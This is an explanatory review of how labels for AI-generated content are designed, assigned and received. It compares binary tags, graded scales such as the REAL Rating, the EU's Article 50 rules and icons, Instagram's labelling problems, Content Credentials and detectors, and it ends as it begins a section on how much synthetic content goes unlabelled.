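# Labels for AI-generated content: detailed disclosure, simple tags and how people respond to them

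## What AI labels are for and why their level of detail is disputed

An AI label is a visible or audible notice that artificial intelligence was used in making a piece of content. It can be a word in the corner of a video, an icon beside a headline or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. Platforms and publishers ask creators for these labels, and governments have begun to require them. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) lists the EU, India, China and New York as places where some advertisements must now carry one. There is much less agreement about how much detail a label should give.

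The right label for an article made with AI is not always obvious. For example, a writer might plan an article herself in a page of notes and have a chatbot turn them into a full draft. She might then rewrite about half of the draft, check the facts and put an AI-generated picture at the top.

Existing and proposed rules and rating schemes would treat her article differently. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* for people who publish their own books define text as "AI-generated" if a tool produced the actual words, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If her article were a short book, Amazon would therefore class the chatbot's text as AI-generated despite her rewriting. If the chatbot had written the outline and she had written the article, Amazon would class the work as "AI-assisted" and would not require her to disclose it. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating*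 (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full AI) for all kinds of media. Words, pictures and sound are rated separately, and the whole work gets the highest level that any part reaches. A picture that comes straight from a prompt is Level 5, so her article would be Level 5 even if she had typed every sentence herself. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification*, a mark for books published in the United States, allows only minimal uses of AI, such as spelling checks and research, and half a chatbot's draft is well over that limit. EU law would probably not require a label on her text, because it exempts text that has had human review and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, as Sekwenz (2026) explains in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*.

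Each of these answers is defensible. They differ partly because their proponents want different things from a label, and partly because any single cutoff for work that mixes human and AI contributions is somewhat arbitrary.

### The forms a label can take

A label is meant for people to read, while marking is a signal in the file that software can read but people normally cannot see. The signal is either metadata or a watermark, which is a subtle statistical pattern in text or a set of tiny changes to the pixels in an image. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's AI Act makes the companies that provide AI systems responsible for marking and those who use the systems responsible for labels.

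When a platform turns a marking into a visible label, the label may imply more than the marking supports. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, point out that a watermark records which model produced the material but not how much a person did before or after. An artist who generates a first sketch and then paints over it may end up with an "AI-generated" tag if the watermark survives the painting and no tag if it doesn't, and neither outcome shows that the picture is part AI and part human work.

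Visible labels come in several forms, which the writer's article can illustrate.

| Form | What it is | On the writer's article |
|---|---|---|
| Binary tag | A label with only two states, present or absent | "AI-generated" |
| Graded label | A label that places content on a scale of three or more steps of AI involvement | "AI level 5 of 5" |
| Detailed disclosure | A text or graphic setting out which tasks AI did, which people did, and who checked the result | "The author planned this article. A chatbot wrote the first draft; she rewrote about half of it and checked the facts. The picture comes from an image generator." |
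| Layered label | A short label that opens to show more detail on request | An "AI" icon; tapping it opens the text above |

Under a binary tagging system, a reader can't tell why an article has no tag. It may contain no AI work, too little to count under the rule, or a lot that nobody declared.

Most AI labels in use are binary tags. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, reviewed the mid-2025 policies of 40 social media platforms and found that disclosure rules depended on whether content had AI-generated components. They name the music service Spotify as one of the few exceptions, with separate disclosures for vocals, instrumentals and post-production. Meta uses a layered label, "AI Info", which has expandable details according to *More Human or More AI?* (2026).

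### Three purposes

*Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023), a policy paper from the MIT Media Lab, argued for settling what a label is for before designing it, and later work has mostly accepted this. The paper separated two goals, showing viewers how content was made and keeping content from deceiving them. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026), an article that grew out of advice to the EU's AI Office, adds a third goal, user empowerment, meaning some real control over what one sees. When considering how much detail a label needs, it is most useful to sort the aims into preventing deception, crediting human work, and letting people choose what to see, because each calls for different information.

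Someone trying not to be deceived needs to know whether the content shows something that did not happen, and the share of AI in its making is a poor guide to that. Sekwenz notes that a political image can mislead without any AI because someone staged it or took it out of context, while a chatbot's draft can be accurate in every line. YouTube's rule, as Gao and colleagues quote it, similarly requires creators to disclose realistic content that a viewer could mistake for a real person, place or event, but not animation or the use of AI for production assistance. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) draws on older journalistic codes that separate documentary evidence from illustration and tell reporters to label re-enactments clearly. If labels are meant to prevent deception, the need for one on the writer's article depends almost entirely on her picture. Readers badly need a label if the picture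 is a photorealistic flooded street in an article about that flood, but hardly need one if it is a watercolour of a desk.

A process label describes how content was made, while a harm label warns that content may mislead, whatever its origin. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) argue that the two need different designs because a harm label is meant to reduce both belief and sharing, whereas a process label applies to both harmless and misleading content, and its designers may want to inform viewers without discouraging them from sharing.

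Credit depends on who did which part of the work. A writer may want it known that she made the plan and wrote half of the sentences, while an illustrator may want it known that nobody drew the picture. Platforms for creative work tend to write their rules with this in mind, but Gao and colleagues found that their thresholds differ. Pixiv, an art-sharing site, requires a label where AI carried out all or most of the production. DeviantArt doesn't require one for a small AI component if the artist made the image's main focus. Medium, a site for essays, exempts only help such as grammar checking, outlining and fact verification. The Authors Guild labels human work instead. Under its rules, an author may accept a grammar checker's word-level suggestions but may not have AI rewrite whole sentences.

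LeeYouk takes the idea of credit furthest, asking creators to record the technique they used, why they used it, the source material and the regions of the image that AI altered. It argues that creators have a reason not to disclose their use of AI if viewers read every label as a warning, and that a fuller account than a one-word tag lets them show they used AI responsibly and be recognised for it.

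Labels can also help readers choose how much AI-generated content they see. A reader may accept that an article is true and honestly credited and still want fewer like it, because she dislikes the style or worries about illustrators' livelihoods. For that, she needs the label to include a value that software can filter by. Pixiv lets people hide AI-generated work from their search results, and Pinterest announced an experiment with a "see fewer" setting for categories such as beauty and art. Helberger and colleagues warn that without tools like these, a label leaves the whole burden of interpretation on the user.

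Each reader also has a cut-off, the level of AI involvement above which they don't want to see content, and these cut-offs can differ. For example, a reader who objects to synthetic pictures but not to AI-assisted prose would want to see an article's text without its synthetic illustration. A single tag on the whole article cannot support that choice. A paragraph of explanation is not enough by itself either, because creators will word it differently and a filter needs fixed fields with fixed values. The REAL scale has fixed values but gives one rating for all the parts, so a reader who objects only to pictures and a reader who objects only to prose would see the same "5".

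### The trade-off

When people and AI both contribute to a work, a detailed label is more accurate than a simple tag. Germani and Spitale describe a newsroom that uses speech-to-text software for its interviews, a summariser for background documents and a text generator for headline ideas, while editors choose, rewrite, check and publish. Labelling the resulting article "AI-generated" would be false, and leaving it unlabelled would hide several uses of AI, but two or three sentences could describe accurately how it was made.

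A single tag can be applied to that newsroom in only two ways. The first is to label any use of AI, which puts a spell-check and a fully synthetic article in the same class. Goumiri and colleagues object that people may then dismiss work in which AI did nothing to compromise human authorship. As AI features spread through ordinary editing software, such a tag also ends up on nearly everything and no longer helps people tell one kind of content from another.

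If a tag covers only some uses of AI, somebody must decide which ones. Amazon and Medium both exempt AI help with an outline. The Authors Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* removed "brainstorming" and "outlining" from its definition, on the ground that a detailed enough AI outline can replace the author's own creativity. Spelling correction seems to be about the only use that everyone agrees to exempt; even the EU's guidelines exempt routine corrections, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. Sekwenz's list of borderline cases includes beauty filters, automatic captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps. Sekwenz would ask whether the AI materially changed what the content communicates, rather than whether anyone used it. That is probably a better question, but it requires judgement, and two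 honest people could answer it differently for the same video.

Germani and Spitale doubt that individual co-created works should carry a visible tag. They observe that nobody labels a photograph "camera-generated" or a chart "software-generated", and they regard generative models as similar tools. But they concede that a generative model proposes content, which a camera or a word processor does not. This seems to weaken the comparison considerably, because readers who wonder whether a person wrote a text are asking about the part that earlier tools left to people. Their narrower argument that a text's origin is no evidence of its accuracy is stronger. They recommend more openness about process together with better information literacy.

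Detailed labels, however, take more attention to read than a short tag, and people scrolling through a feed have little to spare. Helberger and colleagues acknowledge both that labels have to be simple enough not to overwhelm people and that an icon or a short warning often gives too little information to support any meaningful interpretation.

Detailed labels also require more information. To apply a tag that covers any use of AI, somebody only has to know whether AI was used. To place the writer's article on a six-step scale, or to write the account in the table, they also have to know who made the outline, how much of the chatbot's draft survived and whether anyone checked it. For the most part, only the writer knows these details. A watermark will not provide them, and Goumiri and colleagues accept that their scale relies on honest self-assessment by the creator.

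The same dependence makes detailed labels easier to distort slightly. If a rule requires a tag for any use of AI, a writer who used it must conceal that to publish without one. On the REAL scale, text reaches Level 4 if the AI's contribution equals a human co-author's, so she can avoid that level by persuading herself that the chatbot was more of a helper. In a written account, she could say "prepared with AI assistance", which would understate the AI's role without being quite false. A binary tag with a threshold has the same weakness, but only for work close to the threshold.

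How much these drawbacks matter depends on the label's purpose. A few well-placed words are enough to warn people about a fabricated video of a politician, without a production history. A label meant to give credit does need that history, while one meant to help people choose needs several facts in a form short enough for software to compare. Some of the dispute over detail is therefore about what labels are for, and would ease if the parties said which purpose they had in mind. Layered labels would not settle the rest, because the short outer part still needs a cutoff or a scale for AI use, and somebody still has to fill in the detailed inner part honestly.

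Detailed and simple labels go through the same steps. Someone first sets a scale, the set of values the label can take. Each piece of content then receives one of those values. This assignment may rely on the creator's self-declaration (her own statement of AI use), on marking that a platform reads in the file, or on a detector, which is software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. The platform or publisher then displays the label, prominently or behind a click. Readers who notice it infer something about the content, and can infer much more than the label states. Finally, readers or a platform's ranking software use the value for filtering, which means deciding what to show, hide or skip.

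Errors at one step affect later steps but rarely earlier ones. A filter cannot correct a value that the creator misstated, and even an honest creator cannot label her work accurately if no level on the scale fits it. The evidence is easiest to weigh in the same order, starting with the scales.

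## Scales of detail: from one tag to a full production history

### The binary tag

A binary tag records only that somebody judged a rule about AI use to apply. What it leaves out depends partly on its wording, and any fixed wording will be too strong for some content or too vague for the rest. "AI-generated" is false of any work that a person and a model made together, while "Made using AI" is true of all such work but doesn't distinguish slight use of AI from complete use. Miotto and Helberger, two researchers at Dutch universities, warned the European Commission in a consultation response that people may take a plain "AI-generated" flag to mean that AI did everything.

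The EU tried to go further with a two-way classification, dropped it within three months and later brought a version of it back as an option. Many of the arguments for and against graded labels came up in the process.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark what their systems produce so that software can detect it. Deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems professionally, must tell the public about deepfakes. They must do the same for text that AI wrote or altered if they publish it to keep people informed about matters of public interest. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The notice must be clear and reach people no later than their first exposure to the content.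 In plainly artistic, satirical or fictional work, deployers must still disclose a deepfake but may do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

Text is exempt from the labelling duty if it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 set a fairly demanding standard for that review. According to PayTechLaw's *AI Act* (2026), a legal commentary, a knowledgeable person must examine the substance of the text, or an editorial body must be able to approve, change or reject it; a spell-check is not enough. Friedman's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) explains that the guidelines treat grammar fixes, cropping, colour correction and AI translation as minor assistance, while a summary, a substantive rewrite or an object added to a photograph counts as AI generation. The exemption covers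 only text, so an editor who carefully checks a photorealistic synthetic picture and takes responsibility for it still has to label it.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but deployers got no extension for labels. China has required both visible tags and watermarked metadata since 1 September 2025, as Friedman notes.

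Article 50 requires deployers to disclose that content is artificially generated or manipulated, but not how much of it is. The Commission left the design of the labels to a voluntary Code of Practice, which six independent experts drafted over three rounds of consultation.

In December 2025, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) proposed a graded label for content covered by Article 50. The icon would show which of two categories the content belonged to. "Fully AI-generated" meant content that a system produced autonomously, with no authentic human-authored material. "AI-assisted" meant mixed work in which AI affected the meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone, or substantially affected the content of a text. Examples included removing an object, replacing a face, summarising a person's text, and cleaning up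 background noise so that an interview seems to have taken place somewhere else.

The draft gave the purpose of this scheme as signalling "the granularity of the deceitful elements", but the categories measured how much of the content AI had made. The draft was in effect using a process label as a harm label. A genuine interview with one replaced sentence would have been "AI-assisted", while a generated picture of an ordinary rainy street could have been "fully AI-generated", although the interview is much more dangerous.

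Miotto and Helberger welcomed the categories because they would help people understand what AI had contributed, but thought the proposed label was still mainly a warning. They suggested a "quality" label that would describe how AI was used and what safeguards the publisher had in place. Abdallah El Ali, a researcher who took part in the drafting discussions, stressed that it was important to show the nuances of how people and AI work together, according to his institute, CWI.

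The human rights organisation WITNESS opposed the two categories in *Privacy-First Transparency*. It argued that users would struggle to interpret them without a commonly understood taxonomy, and that deployers could not realistically choose between them precisely and consistently. It recommended a single icon, similar to an information symbol, that people could open for further detail. WITNESS objected to making everyone classify content on the face of the label, not to detail itself. It cited no test of the two categories with readers, so its concern about users was a prediction.

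The second draft, of 5 March 2026, had no such categories. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) describes the taxonomy as "completely removed". It gives reasons only for the draft as a whole, citing simpler commitments, more flexibility and a lower compliance burden. In the introduction to *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had made elements going beyond the AI Act voluntary, but they did not mention the taxonomy. That could explain the removal, since Article 50 does not require deployers to state how much AI was involved.

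Outside readers disagreed about the change. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, welcomed the end of what would have been a "significant ongoing classification burden" and compared the new rules on where to place a label to a checklist. AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a newsletter article, suggested that the drafters had tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the scheme. It pointed out that a photographer who removes a power line from a landscape and a propagandist who fabricates a picture of a politician both use generative AI.

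These two readings are compatible, because a boundary that is hard to define is also expensive to apply. AI Central also complained that deployers had no criteria for deciding when a label was due. That was reasonable in March, but the July guidelines have since supplied some criteria. They help a deployer decide whether to label a work, but are less helpful for deciding how much of it to attribute to AI.

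The distinction between generated and altered content partly survived in March. Providers would still have to record in a file's metadata whether AI had generated or manipulated the content, so software could read the difference even where people saw only "AI". Deployers could add a few words to the icon, such as "Manipulated with AI", and attach a second layer describing what had changed. Bontcheva and colleagues reported promising effects of such a layer on trustworthiness but noted that not all deployers would have the technology for it. They therefore proposed a simple common icon first, and a task force to work on an interactive one later that would avoid both information overload and over-labelling.

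### The three EU icons

The Commission published the final Code on 10 June 2026, with an optional icon in three variants. Signing the Code is voluntary. Deployers who sign it must use either the EU icon or an equivalent label wherever a visual label is possible, according to *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* sets out when to use each variant:

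- **Basic icon.** This is for deepfakes or published text that AI had any part in creating. It is also the icon to use with a custom text label or an interactive second layer. The Commission's example is a deepfake video carrying the words "voices generated with", followed by the icon.
- **Fully AI-Generated.** This is for deepfakes or text that came entirely from AI, with "no human-created elements or human editorial control" apart from prompting. Examples include fabricated videos of politicians and AI-generated news summaries.
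- **Partially AI-Modified.** This is for human-made content that already existed and that AI partly changed, turning it into a deepfake or a text on a matter of public interest. Examples are an authentic photograph with a politician's face swapped in, and photographs of an empty apartment that AI has furnished.

The two more specific icons restore much of the December distinction, but using them is optional. Neither fits the writer's article from the opening section. The article is not fully AI-generated, because she planned it and rewrote about half, and it is not partially AI-modified, because there was no human-made article for the chatbot to modify. If she wanted to label the text, only the basic icon would fit, and on its own that icon is a binary tag. Work that people and AI make together from the start is probably common, and a middle category would be most useful for it.

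News summaries seem to have changed category between the two schemes. The December draft listed AI summaries of human-written text as "AI-assisted", but the icon page gives AI-generated news summaries as an example of "fully AI-generated". A summary of a reporter's story can reasonably go in either class, because AI wrote the sentences but a person did the reporting.

The Commission tested the icons on users and reports that performance improved "across all measures" when a text label such as "modified" accompanied the basic icon. It does not name the measures or give the number of participants or the size of the improvement. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* describes the result as an improvement in recognition, which may be narrower than what the Commission meant. This is some evidence that a word or two of detail helps people more than a bare symbol does. It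 does not show that people can tell the "fully" and "partially" icons apart, or that three icons work better than one icon with a well-chosen caption. A caption such as "Voices generated with AI" can also be more informative than either special icon, because it identifies the synthetic part of a video, which "partially AI-modified" does not.

### Six-step scales

Graded scales with more steps are meant to describe the mixed work that the EU's special icons don't cover. The REAL Rating, which Goumiri and colleagues proposed in 2026, is modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Creators answer yes-or-no questions for each medium in the work to arrive at a level. A less formal scale, from a 2025 online discussion of posts written with language models, also runs from 0 to 5.

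| Level | REAL Rating | Informal ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI tools at all | The author never uses language models, for this post or anything else |
| 1 | Automated refinement only, such as spell-checking or audio clean-up | The author uses them, but not for this post |
| 2 | AI helped with ideas, structure or research, and a person made the final work | AI supplied information, but none of the text or pictures |
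| 3 | Some generated parts, which are not the main focus and do not alter the core meaning | Light editing by AI, or generated pictures |
| 4 | Substantial AI contribution, equal to a co-author's in text or central to an image | AI wrote substantial parts |
| 5 | Made entirely from prompts, or an entire document copied from a language model, whatever editing followed | Mostly generated, with a person giving high-level direction |

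Numbers on the two scales are not interchangeable. A picture made from a prompt is Level 5 on the REAL scale and Level 3 on the informal one. The lowest two levels of the informal scale describe the author's habits, so two identical posts made without AI could carry different numbers. A reader who knew only one scale would misread a number from the other, and could not detect the mistake from the number alone.

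Each scale also has trouble at the boundaries between levels. Suppose two writers each publish an article in which half the sentences are their own. The first had a chatbot write a full draft and then replaced half of it, and the second wrote half and had the chatbot write the rest. The REAL definitions put the first writer at Level 5, because later editing does not lower that level, and the second at Level 4, even though the finished articles could be indistinguishable. This rule is defensible because the structure of a full draft tends to survive editing, but it makes the level depend on how the article was written, which the reader can't see.

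Ideas from a model cause a different problem. One participant in the 2025 discussion had written a mathematical post that used a key procedure found by a model. He had written the proof himself, but a model had written the first draft of one summary paragraph, and he could not tell whether the post was Level 3 or Level 4. Another participant thought that using AI for ideas and criticism needed a parallel scale, because a model's suggestions can change what an author argues even if none of its words appear. The REAL Rating puts ideas at Level 2, below any use of generated material, so a book whose central argument came from a chatbot would get a lower level than a book with one generated image.

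Neither scale records whether anyone checked the result. Goumiri and colleagues intend higher levels to indicate a greater risk of invented facts, algorithmic bias and loss of human agency, which is plausible on average. But a Level 2 work can contain a false fact from an AI summary that the author trusted, and an expert may have verified every line of a Level 5 report. For a reader who cares about accuracy, whether anyone checked the work could matter more than its level.

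The REAL paper itself carries a Level 2 rating next to a sentence saying that its team used AI for brainstorming and summarising research. The sentence is more informative than the rating, because Level 2 would also cover a paper whose outline came from a chatbot.

### Percentages and task-by-task accounts

A percentage looks like the natural way to be more precise than six levels. The difficulty is choosing what to count. If one counts the chatbot's sentences that survive in the writer's article, AI's share is about 50 per cent. If one counts the first draft, it is 100 per cent, and if one counts the planning and fact-checking, it is zero. Each of these figures is accurate about something. Unless the label specifies what it measures, readers will probably assume it means the share of the whole work, which is a quantity nobody has defined. (A percentage from a detector is something else again,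 an estimate from the finished text instead of a record of the work.)

Some authors could not give a figure even if the unit were clear. Germani and Spitale discuss *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian writer Andrea Colamedici published under an invented author's name. He later revealed that he had combined his own writing with passages from ChatGPT and Claude that he had selected and edited. He said it was impossible to state clearly who wrote what. The book was an experiment in joint authorship, so he may have had an interest in saying this, but anyone who has revised a paragraph several times with a chatbot will recognize the difficulty.

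A task-by-task account, such as the detailed disclosure for the writer's article in the opening section, separates the contributions to ideas, words, images and checking, which a single number has to merge. Germani and Spitale give the case of a research group that uses a model to restructure an introduction and tighten the prose. In their view, it matters to readers that AI helped only with editing and flow, that people checked the factual claims independently, and that nothing was fabricated. Only an account in words can convey all of this. Miotto and Helberger found that users in several studies had asked for this kind of information, including which software made an image and which parts of it AI had altered. Researchers have also tried presenting it through timelines and chatbots.

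Accounts are hard to compare because creators word them differently and software cannot easily sort them. Keeping a detailed record also takes work. The December draft of the EU Code would have required publishers relying on the exemption for reviewed text to keep a kind of production record, with the date of review, an approval reference and file identifiers. According to Cooley, the March draft replaced those logs with the name of the person responsible and an overview of how the organisation ensures adequate review.

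Software writes the fullest production histories. Content Credentials, which follow an industry standard called C2PA, are signed metadata recording who created a file, which tools they used and what they changed. If anyone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. Such a history can be much more exact than a person's recollection, but it covers only what happened inside tools that support the standard. In the writer's case, it might log the image generator but omit her handwritten notes and fact-checking phone calls. It is also a marking, not a label, and most readers will see none of it unless a platform displays a summary. The platform then has to choose between a tag, a scale and a paragraph.

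### The writer's article under each scheme

To compare the schemes, suppose the writer's article is about a recent flood and the picture is a photorealistic image of a flooded street. She publishes the article professionally and takes editorial responsibility for it. The table lists the label each scheme would give.

| Scheme | Her text | Her picture | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
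| Binary tag for any AI use | "AI-generated", for the whole article | The same tag | That she planned it, rewrote half and checked the facts |
| Article 50 | No label required | A label disclosing that it is artificial | That a chatbot wrote the first draft |
| Draft EU categories, December 2025 | None required; "AI-assisted" if she chose to label it | "Fully AI-generated" | Which parts of the text are hers |
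| EU icons, June 2026 | None required; the basic icon if she chose to label it | "Fully AI-Generated" | How much the chatbot contributed to the text |
| REAL Rating | Level 5, although she might argue for 4 | Level 5, so 5 for the whole article | Whether the 5 comes from the text or the picture |
| Informal ladder | Level 4 | Level 3 | Whether anyone checked it |
| Percentage | 50% of the final words, or 100% of the first draft | 100% | Which of these the figure measures |
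| Task-by-task account | Her plan, the chatbot's draft, her rewriting and her checks | "From an image generator" | Little, if the account is honest |

The same text can therefore be accurately and honestly left unlabelled, labelled only "AI" or given the top level of a six-step scale. If the picture were a watercolour of a desk, it would need no label under Article 50, but its REAL level would still be 5.

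### The continuum argument

Germani and Spitale argue that the categories themselves are the problem. They describe creative work with AI as a continuum of interaction and revision, with human judgement involved throughout. On that view, there is often no correct answer to whether a person or a machine made a work, and a tag that gives one creates a false binary. A tag based on a watermark also creates a false binary, because the signal usually survives light editing and disappears after heavy editing instead of fading gradually.

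One reply is that every scale needs arbitrary boundaries, including the graded scales that people propose as a remedy. A binary tag has one boundary and a six-step scale has five, so with the longer scale more works will fall close to a boundary and more creators will be unsure which label to choose. The mathematical post from the 2025 discussion is an example. But mistakes on a longer scale are less serious, because putting a work at Level 4 when it belongs at Level 3 misleads readers less than tagging a mostly human work "AI-generated". If AI involvement were a single quantity, this would be a good argument for more steps, up to the point where creators could no longer tell neighbouring steps apart.

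AI involvement varies in more than one way, so graded scales probably don't describe a continuum. For example, an essay with a chatbot's argument in the author's own sentences and an essay with the author's argument in a chatbot's sentences have no natural order. A scale has to impose one, and people who care about different things will reject different orders. Adding steps to the scale doesn't solve this.

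A boundary can be somewhat arbitrary and still be useful. A speed limit is arbitrary within a few kilometres an hour, but drivers can follow it because they can measure their speed, and it roughly tracks danger. The EU's definition of a deepfake has some of the same merit. It depends on whether content would falsely appear authentic, so it treats a photograph with one swapped face and a wholly generated photograph alike, as it should if the aim is to prevent deception. People can at least argue about hard cases by looking at the picture. The boundary between "AI-assisted" and "fully AI-generated" is harder to defend in this way, because it depends on the unseen history of the work and does not closely track any one thing readers want to know.

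Narrower questions about AI use have fewer hard cases. For most articles, it is clear whether AI produced the picture at the top and whether a person checked the facts. But often no one can say how much of the article came from AI, not even the person who wrote it.

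## How a label is assigned, and how often it is wrong

Even when a scale suits a piece of content, a person or a system still has to choose the value. Platforms work from three inputs. A declaration reports what the creator remembers and is willing to admit, marking records what some of the creator's tools did, and a detector measures how closely the finished work resembles known AI output.

### Self-declaration

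In most cases the creator flips a switch when uploading a post, and the platform displays a tag. A few services ask for more; Steam, a store for PC games, has developers fill in a form about their AI use. Self-declaration could be the most informative of the three inputs, because the creator usually knows things about the work that nobody else does. But a switch records only a yes or no, so most of that knowledge never reaches the reader.

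A missing declaration is hard to interpret, partly because platforms' rules differ. Gao and colleagues found that just over two-thirds of the 40 platforms they studied had explicit rules on AI-generated content, while the rest relied on their general moderation policies. In mid-2025 TikTok required creators to label realistic AI scenes and people, but accepted a hashtag or a line in the description instead of the official label. Meta required a declaration for photorealistic video and realistic audio but not for still images, so someone could post a photorealistic fake photograph on Instagram without declaring it and still follow the rules. One of Meta's help pages gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example of content that needed no label.

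Platforms also can't check a declaration without using one of the other two inputs, and creators often have reasons to declare less than they should. Instagram's optional "AI creator" badge, launched in May 2026, applied to whole accounts and had no effect on reach. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* objected that creators were neither rewarded for using the badge nor penalized for skipping it.

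### Marking

The company behind an image generator adds a marking to the image file, and editing software that supports Content Credentials may add its own entries. When the creator uploads the file, the platform's software checks for these signals, and the platform's rules determine which label, if any, people see.

A valid credential is strong evidence that somebody used a particular tool. It can also indicate how much AI was used, because the record can distinguish a fully generated picture from a photograph with one altered region. It is much less useful for prose, because the metadata is lost when a writer copies text from a chatbot and pastes it into an article.

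The absence of a label is weak evidence that an image was made without AI. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) reports that Instagram flagged a photograph edited with Photoshop's generative tool, but did not flag it after the photography site's staff pasted it onto a blank document and saved it again. Some generators never add the metadata. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in 2026 that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai, although Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the group behind the standard. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms also sometimes used the data internally without displaying it.

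### Instagram's labels from 2024 to 2026

Accurate marking can also lead to a misleading label. In May 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" if it detected industry-standard signals of AI use or people declared it. Photographers soon found the label on their own photographs. In one case PetaPixel reported, the photographer had removed a speck of dust from a picture of the Galata Tower in Istanbul.

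Two days later, PetaPixel's *Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) pointed out that removing a trash can with Photoshop's Generative Fill triggered the label, while removing it with the older Content-Aware Fill did not, even if the finished pictures looked the same. Because Instagram said little about its method, PetaPixel staff had to test Photoshop's tools to learn which ones triggered the label for *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'* (2024).

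The metadata in these cases was correct, since the photographers had used generative AI. Meta introduced the error by turning a record of one small edit into a tag that people could easily take to describe the whole picture. A graded label could have avoided this if Meta's software had read how much the tool changed as well as which tool was used.

Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024, which was harder to call false but less informative. That September, it moved the label into the post's menu for content only edited with AI, but kept it visible on content it detected as AI-generated.

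Users rarely open even the visible label. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed "AI info" labels more than a trillion times, and users clicked or otherwise acted on them about 60 million times, or roughly once per 17,000 displays. Meta counted a display whenever the app rendered the label, so many users may have scrolled past without noticing it. A notice inside a menu presumably reaches even fewer people.

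In September 2026, users again complained about Instagram's labels. *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, says users found an "AI Content" label on images after minor edits, such as removing a background in the design program Canva, while images generated by AI models went without one. Background removal tools often use machine learning to find the outline of the subject, so AI arguably took part in those edits. Most people, however, would take "AI Content" to mean that the picture contains synthetic imagery, and removing a background adds none.

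gen-ai.news could not tell whether the cause was badly read metadata, an overly broad detection model or gaps in the support from outside tools. Creators are in the same position. A photographer whose metadata set off the label can try a different tool, but one whose picture merely resembles AI output has no obvious remedy. These were users' reports rather than a sample, so they establish that Instagram made both kinds of error but not how often.

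Meta tightened its labelling rules on 2 December 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Instagram and Facebook now require labels on realistic AI-generated images as well as video and audio, and will limit the reach of content that lacks one. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will lose recommendations to new audiences. Obviously unreal content and images with minimal edits are exempt, which should protect a photographer who removes a speck of dust, if Meta's software can recognise a minimal edit. Accounts built around an AI persona must carry an "AI-generated profile" label or lose reach, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves need not add it.

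Instagram conceded in its announcement that "our systems may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). A creator who receives a notice can request a review or declare that she used AI. This could make the data worse, because a photographer flagged by mistake may find it quicker to falsely declare that she used AI than to wait for a review. The records would then show the mistake as her own statement.

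### Detectors

A detector is a statistical model trained on examples of human and AI work. It gives each new item a score, and the platform labels items that score above a threshold it chooses. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the platform has to decide which mistake is worse.

A detector can establish that the finished work resembles AI output, but not the order of events or who had the ideas. Suppose the flood writer wrote every sentence herself and then asked a chatbot to smooth the prose. Much of the final wording would be the chatbot's, and a detector might class the article with texts that a chatbot wrote from a one-line prompt. If she had instead taken the chatbot's argument and put it entirely in her own words, the detector would probably class the article as human-written.

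Substack, a newsletter platform, lets readers scan a text with a detector called Pangram, which divides it into AI, AI-assisted and human shares. This gives more detail than a single verdict and does not require the writer's cooperation. But the shares describe only the wording, so even a perfectly accurate scan would not show how much work the writer did.

X is testing automated labels that give reasons. At an industry event on 10 November 2026, its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed labels that indicate how AI was used in a post and why the system flagged it (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). X hopes that creators who know the reason will dispute errors more precisely, and it can then train the system on their replies. This is an advantage over a bare tag, but readers may trust the specific description more than a bare tag from the same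 software, because it looks like a record of the creator's process even though it is an inference.

### How much synthetic content carries a label

Two groups have measured how often labels are missing, using complementary methods. The first, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), studied what people post. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, they searched TikTok and Instagram in June 2025 for 13 hashtags on subjects such as Donald Trump, the Pope, history and health. They ran the searches for Spain, Germany and Poland and examined the top 30 results of each search.

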